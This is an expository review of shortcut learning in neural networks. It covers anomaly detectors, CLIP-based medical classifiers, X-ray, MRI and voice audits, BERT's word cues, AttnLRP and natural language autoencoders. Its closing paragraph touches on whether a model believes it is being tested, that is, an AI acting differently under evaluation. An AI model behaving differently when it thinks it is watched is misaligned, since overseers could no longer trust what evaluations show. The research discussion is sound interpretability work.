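Changing a cue and watching the output can show that a model uses it. But if one of these searches finds no shortcut for a class, that is weak evidence that none exists, because each search examines only a few clusters, neurons or components per class. There may also be cues that none of these searches can detect. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender or race, because a heatmap cannot highlight them.

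### Anomaly detectors and image noise

LRP can explain some models trained without labels by dividing a score other than a class score such as "horse". An anomaly detector, for example, learns from images of flawless products and scores each new image by how much it differs from them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses LRP to explain the scores of D2Neighbors, a simple detector that compares images pixel by pixel. The detector's score is roughly the squared distance from the new image to the most similar flawless images. LRP divides the score among those flawless images, with the largest shares going to the closest ones, and then divides each share among the pixels according to their squared differences.

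To see whether the detector relied on coarse or fine patterns, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP divide it among frequencies as well as pixels. The detector responded mostly to the real defects, but a considerable part of the score came from fine detail elsewhere, such as wood grain or the individual bristles of a toothbrush.

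Many small differences can add up to more than a few large ones. If a defect changes 20 pixels by 1 unit each and noise changes 10,000 pixels by 0.05 units each, the defect adds 20 to the squared distance and the noise adds 10,000 × 0.05² = 25. If the detector added up the absolute differences instead of their squares, the defect would still add 20, but the noise would add 500.

The researchers then removed this noise by replacing the crude method they had used to shrink the photographs, which leaves speckle, with a better one that smooths it away. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects the detector catches. Across five kinds of product, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. A version that used plain differences fell further, from 0.93 to 0.74, as the example suggests. PatchCore,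 a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

Blurring every image before training and testing raised D2Neighbors to 0.93 on the smoother photographs and PatchCore to 0.96, which supports the view that the fine detail caused the problem. The mechanism differs from that of the source tag, though, because noise raises the score of every image, defective or not. When the noise disappeared, more defective products fell below the alarm threshold. Resetting the threshold might have recovered part of the loss, but a factory would first have to notice the change.

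*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the explanations of several anomaly detectors with hand-drawn outlines of the defects. Every detector relied on the wrong pixels in at least some cases, each in a different way. Combining the detectors reduced the problem.

### Shortcuts in learned representations

Many pretrained models turn an image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), called its representation, and developers train small classifiers on these lists. Because these models have no score to explain, Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between two images, calculated as the dot product of their representations. They used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image.

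Take two chest X-rays and a representation of only two numbers. For scan A these are 3 and 1, and for scan B they are 2 and 2, so the similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Suppose LRP finds that A's first number consists of 2 from printed text and 1 from the lungs, B's first number comes entirely from text, and both second numbers come from the lungs. Multiplying the parts gives:

- text in A with text in B: 2 × 2 = 4
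- lungs in A with text in B: 1 × 2 = 2
- lungs in A with lungs in B: 1 × 2 = 2

The pairs add up to 8, and half of the similarity comes from text that both scans contain.

Kauffmann and colleagues found this kind of similarity in PubMedCLIP, a version of the image model CLIP adapted to medical images. They trained a small classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19. All the positive scans came from a mixed collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH scan correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative GitHub scans. The 40% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 25 scans, but the pattern fits the explanations. BiLRP traced the similarity between positive scans to their printed annotations. In the NIH scans, marks in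 the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19, and the negative GitHub scans lacked these marks.

The researchers then tested three general image models, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP, on eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by giving similar representations to two altered crops of the same picture, while CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions. For trucks, the researchers pasted onto every test image a logo like the one on some photographs of garbage trucks. For fish, they separated photographs with people from those without, and reweighted those with people so that no species dominated.

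| Accuracy of a classifier built on | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| A network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The logo result is convincing. BiLRP had shown that only CLIP used the logo to match garbage trucks, and only CLIP's accuracy dropped by more than a percentage point when the logo was added. CLIP predicted "garbage truck" in over half of its errors on the altered images, compared with less than 15% for the other models. Removing the five internal feature maps that responded most to text brought CLIP's accuracy on images with the logo back to 85.0%. The same kind of watermark hardly affected VGG-16 in the SpRAy audit, so auditing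 one model does not show how another will use a cue, even when the photographs are the same.

The fish result is less clear. BiLRP showed that all three models matched photographs by the people holding the fish, with CLIP relying mainly on their faces. But SimCLR did equally badly on photographs without people, so its lower accuracy is not good evidence of a shortcut. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse when people were present. The errors are more informative. In photographs with people, over 70% of the wrong answers from SimCLR and Barlow Twins were among the six species that people most often hold in the training photographs, compared with 55% for the network trained with labels.

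Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these flaws more to the training method than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture to its caption, and a person in the middle of a picture tends to appear in both crops that SimCLR compares. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two models, so comparing it with them cannot separate the effects of the training method and the data.

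### How a classifier inherits the flaw

The COVID-19 classifier shows how a flaw spreads. One can write its output as

f(x) = Σ α_i ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x_i)⟩ + θ,

where the x_i are the training scans, α_i is the learned weight of each, ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and θ is a constant. Each training scan pulls a new scan towards its own class in proportion to their similarity. If the similarity comes from printed text, a healthy patient's scan with the wrong kind of text can end up among the positive ones. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* has published, warns that the effect can spread to all the specialised models built on the same foundation.

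Not every such model will fail. CLIP's sensitivity to text harmed the truck classifier because the classifier's training photographs linked a logo to one class. Without such a link, a classifier could learn to give the text little weight. A representation that encodes little about fish is harder to work with, because the classifier has little else to learn from. Correcting the pretrained model would help every later classifier, whereas classifiers have to be corrected again for each new task.

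### Searching a network with text

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate much of the inspection with Mobile-CLIP, a relative of CLIP. For each neuron, their tool collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part and averages their Mobile-CLIP representations. Mobile-CLIP represents text in the same space, so an auditor can type "watermark" and get a list of neurons that respond to watermarks. Concept relevance propagation then shows which classes each neuron affects.

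The researchers applied the tool to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the "ox" class, they listed expected concepts such as curved horns. Some relevant neurons matched nothing on the list. The researchers inspected these by hand and found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. Many of the photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen. The watermark neuron was also highly relevant for "safe", "bulletproof vest" and "Lakeland terrier".

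Next, they generated pictures that contained the suspected cues but no ox. When the pictures contained only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, the network's "ox" score easily separated them from real ox photographs, with an AUC above 0.98. When they contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. Testing cues one at a time can therefore underestimate a shortcut that depends on several of them.

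In each of another 26 classes, the researchers found at least one relevant neuron for a spurious or background concept, such as snow for "shovel" or a child for "screwdriver". This is much weaker than finding a harmful cue as Neuhaus and colleagues define it, because a neuron can contribute to a score without changing the model's prediction.

The tool also depends on the model that interprets the neurons. If Mobile-CLIP gives as much weight to text and faces as CLIP does, it could describe a neuron by the lettering in its images when the neuron responds to something else. Dreyer and colleagues reduce this risk by cropping the images, and an auditor can reduce it further by looking at the images on which an important label was based.

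Knowing what a network represents also doesn't show whether its predictions use that information. *How BiomedCLIP Builds Its Understanding of Chest X-Rays, Layer by Layer* uses 2,500 scans to examine another medical model related to CLIP. The early layers group the scans by brightness, orientation and type of hardware, and signs of disease become distinct only in later layers. A pneumonia classifier built on this model might use the hardware information or ignore it. To find out, one would have to trace the relevance for individual diagnoses or alter the scans.

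## Audits of medical models

Hospitals differ in their equipment and in how common a disease is among their patients. If researchers pool scans from a hospital where pneumonia is common with scans from one where it is rare, any trace of the scanner in the images helps a model predict the diagnosis. Audits have found possible shortcuts of this kind in models for X-rays, brain scans and voice recordings. Some of the tests show that a model used a shortcut, while others show only that one was available.

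### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the NIH's hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of scans labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The Mount Sinai labels also counted a scan as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

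The researchers used AUC to measure how well scans with pneumonia were ranked above scans without it. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan reached 0.861. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' scans with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without it. The AUC of such a rule is the average of these two shares.

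The network's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on the NIH scans. The pooled score was higher because it included many comparisons between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at the NIH. The drop in Indiana is therefore largely due to the inflated pooled score. Networks trained on scans from just one of the hospitals did no better in Indiana, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.725. Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, so all the Indiana figures are imprecise.

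A further experiment gives better evidence. The researchers built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
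| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network performed better at the hospitals in its training data but worse in Indiana.

Explanations played a small part in this study. Zech and colleagues made heatmaps for a different network, which they had trained to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. The heatmaps highlighted the corners and the metal token that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. Hiding the token would not have removed the cue, because when the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The cue was therefore present across most of a typical scan, but these results don't show which parts of it the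 pneumonia network used.

Using scans from only one hospital may not solve the problem either. Another network distinguished ward scans from emergency department scans at Mount Sinai without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many developers took all their COVID-19 scans from one source and all their other scans from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive scans from a GitHub collection and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also built a second dataset with both kinds of scan from the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to be less prone to this problem.

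DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new scans from the same sources as their training data, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, their advantage over guessing shrank by roughly half. Performance still dropped when the researchers used simpler models, and when they counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

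To help identify the cues, the researchers then used expected gradients, an explanation method that averages integrated gradients over many reference images. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows, image corners or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative scans into positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders, so both real signs of disease and spurious cues distinguished the sources.

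To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative scan. The negative scan's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%, and only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches raised it more. The positive scan's probability fell from over 99.99% to 98.7%, so other cues in that scan were enough that the network would still have called it positive without its original marker.

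DeGrave and colleagues warn that a model can perform well at a new hospital and still rely on shortcuts. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative scans in both datasets, and networks could also recognise a patient's sex at unfamiliar hospitals, so part of the remaining performance may come from such cues. The researchers' conclusion that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19 is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external score depended on shortcuts.

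Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a model can seem to behave well on a few X-rays, but its problems become clear only over many images. This is also the argument for clustering explanations.

### Alzheimer's disease and the edge of the brain

Skull-stripping, the removal of non-brain tissue from an MRI scan, is a common step before training a classifier and tends to raise its accuracy. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Christian Tinauer and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz investigated why. They used 990 scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from ADNI, a large research collection. They kept each person's scans together when dividing the data, so that a network could not improve its accuracy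 by recognising someone from training.

The researchers trained the same small network on eight versions of the scans, four with the whole head and four with only the brain. In each group, one version had normal brightness. In the other three, points brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black, which removes the texture of grey and white matter but keeps shapes. The thresholds were percentages of the typical brightness of white matter. The table gives average accuracy over repeated training runs, on ADNI scans and on the researchers' own scans from Graz.

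| Brightness | ADNI, whole head | ADNI, stripped | Graz, whole head | Graz, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71% | 82% | 72% | 73% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 63% | 78% | 53% | 58% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 73% | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78% | 82% | 70% | 68% |

On ADNI, skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten points, and removing the texture from stripped scans lowered it by at most four. In LRP heatmaps made with the positive-part rule, most of the relevance was at the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on volume and on the sharp outline that stripping creates, and call this a shortcut.

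The brain's outline is a less clear-cut shortcut than a hospital's marker. The brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors use its volume as a sign of the disease, so a network that responds to the outline may be detecting real shrinkage. The Graz scans are stronger evidence of a problem, because the advantage of skull stripping almost disappeared on them. This may be because stripping produced systematically different brain volumes in the two collections, even though the preprocessing was identical.

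The accuracy on black-and-white scans shows that shape is enough to do well on ADNI, but not that a network given the full scan uses only shape. On the Graz scans, two of the stripped black-and-white versions fell to 58% and 52%, while the version with normal brightness stayed at 73%, so that network had probably learned something besides the outline.

The researchers also ran SpRAy on all eight versions. Only the whole-head version with the highest threshold produced heatmap clusters that matched the division into patients and healthy people. One of these clusters had relevance in the left insular cortex, a fold deep in the side of the brain. A similar cluster also had relevance in the skull, an unexpected basis for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease.

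No cluster isolated a strategy based on stripping in the normal-brightness stripped scans. This is unsurprising because every stripped scan has the artificial edge, so the edge does not distinguish one from another. The network's false alarms formed two clusters, one with relevance in the temporal lobe and one with more relevance around the fluid-filled ventricles. The evidence against skull-stripping therefore comes mainly from the comparison of preprocessing versions and from the Graz scans.

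### Silence in voice recordings

Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus, a collection used in dementia research. Those parts should reveal little about how someone speaks. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) looked for the same problem in five other collections.

Classifiers were trained separately on the full recordings, on only the first second, and on the gaps between speech, which were joined together. No speaker appeared in both training and testing. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. The ranges cover three ways of turning sound into numerical features.

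| Collection | What the classifier predicts | First second | Gaps only | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.75–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.72–0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.66–0.75 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.69–0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54–0.67 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.74–0.87 |
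| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.60–0.71 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.68–0.85 |

Every speaker in UCLASS stutters, so there was no diagnosis to predict. The UCLASS result shows that a model can identify the recording site from the gaps. A diagnostic model could use this as a shortcut if patients and healthy people were recorded in different places.

TORGO is the most striking case, because the gaps were at least as informative as the speech. But it has only 15 speakers, so a test set with a fifth of them contains about three people. The depression scores are less alarming than they look, because about 76% of the participants are not depressed and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. In MDVR-KCL, the gaps were close to useless while the full recordings worked fairly well, as one would hope.

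Jouaiti and Ma did not identify which sounds carried the information. On TORGO, Shapley values indicated that loudness was a cue, and loudness depends on the microphone's distance and settings. After they evened out the loudness, the gaps still gave a score of 0.92, so loudness was not the only usable cue. Noise-removal software lowered the score for TORGO's gaps to between 0.71 and 0.74, which suggests that background noise was part of the cue. The gaps may also contain breathing or faint speech, because the program that found them initially counted sounds as speech only if it rated them very likely to be speech. Some of the information could therefore come from the disorder itself.

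### Two machines of the same model

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examines photoacoustic images, which are made by sending laser pulses into tissue and recording the resulting ultrasound. The images show the calves of 142 healthy people and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. They came from two machines of the same model.

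After the researchers corrected visible faults, such as streaks from broken sensors, a network could still tell the machines apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. With all six wavelengths, it reached 0.98 even on squares 3 millimetres wide, each about 1% of the image. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

They then varied how closely health and machine were linked in the training data, measured by a correlation φ between −1 and 1. With equal groups, a φ of 0.5 in either direction means that three quarters of the patients were scanned on one machine and three quarters of the healthy people on the other. A network trained with such a link did well only when the test data had a similar or stronger link in the same direction. Bias was already visible at a φ of 0.25, and with a complete link the predictions depended only on the machine. Performance was stable when the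 training data had no link. The two machines were different versions of the same scanner model, so part of the effect may come from the version.

Grad-CAM uses gradients to find the regions whose internal features support a class. Without the bias, its heatmaps highlighted the central tissue. As the bias grew stronger, they shifted to noisy areas deep in the tissue and then to pixels above the skin. Bender and colleagues could see this shift because they had an unbiased network for comparison. An auditor with only one network might mistake relevance deep in the calf for a sign of disease.

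### Screening a dataset before training

The two machines were easy to tell apart in every experiment, but this did harm only when the machine also predicted health. *Data AUDIT* (2023) turned these two conditions into a way of screening medical images before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, extended it to text and tables. Their tool, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It calculates two numbers for each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a scan:

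- **Utility** is how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with an adjustment for chance.
- **Detectability** is how well a model can recover the attribute from the scan or text. The tool trains a model to predict the attribute and calculates the same quantity between the predicted and true values.

A model can infer an attribute from the disease itself. For example, if a disease mostly affects old people, a model could estimate age by recognising the disease. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate models for each diagnosis when the disease affects the data.

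Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with the task of separating malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The photographs' original height was still detectable after the researchers had resized them all to the same square. Height is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. To see what effect a utility of about 0.05 could have in practice, they added an artificial marker with the same utility, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the marker always indicated the wrong answer. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the marker was perfectly visible and its meaning was reversed.

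The task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients in excerpts from medical records. The clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of its three versions, which an audit limited to patients' characteristics would have missed.

G-AUDIT can rank only attributes that someone has recorded. If nobody had recorded which horse photographs carried a source tag, it could not have listed the tag. A genuine sign of disease may also score high on both measures, so an expert still has to judge each high-scoring attribute. Because the tool does not examine the diagnostic model, it can show that a shortcut is a risk but not that the model uses it.

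*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a method that screens the images themselves for particular cues. If a network built to detect one cue can separate positive from negative scans, the cue is linked to the diagnosis. In this screen, sharpness and contrast differed with the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents a more general tool, AutoQC, which summarises a collection and flags scans for a person to check.

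### What each test proves

| Test | What a positive result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| External data | Performance does not carry over to another hospital | The cause, and any shortcut that works at both hospitals |
| Covering the organ | The model can reach its answers without the organ | Which cue it uses, and whether it also uses the organ when visible |
| Heatmaps | Where the relevance lies in particular scans | What the model computes there, and whether the cue is decisive |
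| Clustering of heatmaps | Some scans have a distinct pattern of relevance | Whether the pattern is a shortcut, and any cue that all scans share |

Covering the organ in an image gives the most direct evidence that a model does not need signs of the disease. Jouaiti and Ma describe a study by Haynes and colleagues in which covering the lungs did not affect the performance of certain COVID-19 classifiers. Training a new classifier on only the silent gaps in speech recordings is a weaker test. It can show that the dataset contains a usable cue outside the speech, but a classifier trained on full recordings might still rely on the speech.

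A plausible heatmap is weak evidence that a model is sound. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them. Its LRP heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists consider important for COVID-19, but differences between its results on internal and external data still suggested dataset bias. A cue such as sharpness or contrast affects the lungs as much as the rest of the scan, so a classifier that relied on it could produce a heatmap that looks medically correct.

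## Text classifiers and language models

Text models also get right answers through shortcuts, but the cue is often an ordinary word, or a relation between two sentences, that a sound model would also use. Heatmaps are therefore less likely to make the shortcut obvious than with the source tag. Most of the firm evidence on text comes from changing the text or a model's internal features and checking whether the answers change.

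### Two high scores that depended on word cues

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension in the best of 20 runs, three points below the average for untrained people. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are assumptions linking the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

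Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, suspected that BERT was responding to particular words in the warrants. They measured each word's coverage, the share of items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants, and its productivity, the share of those items in which that warrant is right. "Not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Choosing the warrant with "not", and guessing when both or neither had it, would therefore be right in 0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50% = 57% of cases. On the test items alone, this rule would score only about 52%, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's result. But BERT reached 71% when trained and tested on the warrants without the claim or the reason, so the warrants must contain other cues.

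Niven and Kao neutralised these cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated. The negation makes the other warrant correct, so each word in the warrants now appears equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing. They conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This goes slightly too far, because a model that understood the original arguments but overlooked the negation would choose the same warrant for both versions of an item, get one of them right, and also score 50%. The word cues are still the more likely explanation, given the 71% score from warrants alone.

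*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task. The researchers suspected that the model used three rules that each predict "implied" whenever the second sentence repeats material from the first.

| Material repeated | Pair for which the rule fails | MNLI training examples for and against the rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule fails |
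|---|---|---|---|
| Any words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 | 16% |

The accuracies come from HANS, a test set in which the rules give the right answer for half of the pairs. BERT classified 95% to 99% of that half correctly. Crowd workers were right about 76% of the time and did equally well on both halves, so sentence difficulty does not explain BERT's pattern of errors.

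The training data seem to be the main cause. After the researchers added 30,000 training examples built from the same templates as HANS, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. But when they left out passive sentences that imply the second sentence, BERT got every test example of that kind wrong. Most of the remaining passive examples had the answer "not implied", so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one.

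Later models have scored higher on both tasks. In *Towards LogiGLUE*, Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues (2023) report 72% and 77% for two versions of the language model Flan-T5 on what appears to be the mirrored argument data. However, both versions had been trained on data of the same kind, and Niven and Kao found that such training allows a model to do better than guessing by using combinations of words in the claim and the warrant. On HANS, where always answering "implied" would score 50%, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. Current large models are probably much better at both tasks, but the test sets have been public since 2019, so a high score could be partly due to the answers being in the training data.

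### Relevance in a sentence

BERT and today's language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. LRP gives each number a relevance score, and researchers add up a token's scores to get its total relevance. Each layer mixes information from different tokens, so part of a word's relevance can reflect how it affects the model's representation of other words.

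This makes the rules in the table hard to spot. A model that only checks for shared words and a model that works out who paid whom would both give relevance to "doctor", "paid" and "actor". The second model should also depend on "was" and "by", but an auditor could easily overlook missing relevance on two small words. The opponent's paddle in *Pong* caused the same difficulty, because a sound player might watch it too.

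### Passing relevance through attention

Attention moves information between tokens in a transformer. To compute the output for one token, it assigns a score x_j to every token *j* available to that token. The softmax function turns the scores into weights s_j that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum o = Σ s_j v_j, where v_j is a value calculated from token *j*. The basic LRP rule assumes that a layer's weights are fixed, but attention weights depend on the input, so some of the relevance may belong to them too.

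*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to the transformer but stopped the backward pass at the attention heads, which each compute one set of weights, to find out which heads mattered. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the blocks between them.

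AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the relevance R of an output equally between weights and values, then passes the weights' share back to the scores. Leaving out the small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero, its rules for one output number are:

- R(v_j) = R(s_j) = s_j v_j R / 2o
- R(x_j) = x_j × (R(s_j) − s_j Σ_k R(s_k))

Suppose a token attends to two others, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 8, and that its output of 3 + 2 = 5 has a relevance of 5. The values then receive relevance of 1.5 and 1, and so do the weights. Attention scores of 1.1 and 0 would produce these weights, so the first score receives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41 and the second receives 0. The first score's relevance is negative because raising that score shifts attention away from the second token, which has the larger value.

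The relevances of the values and scores add up to 2.09 instead of 5. The remaining 2.91 is lost, much as relevance is lost to a bias, because the token would still attend to both other tokens if their scores were zero. A user who wants the total to stay constant has to account for this remainder.

A program can calculate all the relevance scores in one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes this method, which multiplies the input by a gradient computed with modified rules for attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps.

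Achtibat and colleagues reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives they tested on several transformers, including Llama 2 and Flan-T5. They altered parts of the input in order of relevance and measured the effect on the output. A weakness of the equal split is that it depends on how the software groups a calculation. If a program computes a product as (a × b) × c, then c receives half the relevance and a and b receive a quarter each. If it computes a × (b × c), the output is the same, but a receives half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines disagreements between LRP and leave-one-out, a form of occlusion. A developer who finds a suspicious word with LRP can check it by leaving the word out.

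### Removing gender from a profession classifier

A cue that many different words can express may be easier to find inside the model than in the input text. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) attributes predictions to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People then work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

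Multiplying the change in a feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature gives an estimate of the feature's effect on a prediction. If a feature has a value of 2 and the gradient is 1.5, setting the feature to zero should lower the output by about 3. Features with large effects, and the links between them, form a circuit.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could label every example correctly from gender alone. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, that rule would score 50%.

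A person inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those related to gender rather than profession. Accuracy on the balanced set rose from roughly 60% to nearly 90%, and retraining the classifier without those features raised it to over 90%. The correction required no female professors or male nurses in the training data. This is a strong result because a developer with a biased dataset lacks those examples.

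However, the task favoured the method, because the model was small and a person could easily recognise the unwanted concept and separate it from the intended one. A sparse autoencoder also misses part of each activation. The circuits in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which are for the same kind of classifier, include error terms for the missed parts that affect the prediction. If a cue lies in those parts, there is no feature for a person to switch off.

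### Translating activations into text

Inspecting features one by one takes a lot of work. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in English. Šekrst and Geld explain the procedure:

1. A copy of the language model receives the activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
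2. A shortened copy reads only this description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small squared distance between the original and the reconstruction.

The published versions recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. They have also helped researchers find a flaw in training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language, and the descriptions indicated that the model was treating such a user as Russian. This led the researchers to training examples with translated prompts but untranslated responses.

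In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld objected that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the activation, the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

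Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tests support this. Removing individual true claims from the descriptions hurt reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones. This suggests that the score partly depends on closeness to the topic. The rate of invented details did not fall during training. All the removed claims were about the input text, so the test provides no direct evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning.

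The developers had already conceded part of the objection by recommending that users look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where people most want to use the tool, such as for finding out whether a model believes it is being tested. Changing the prompts can show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but that state might only represent how artificial the prompt looks.

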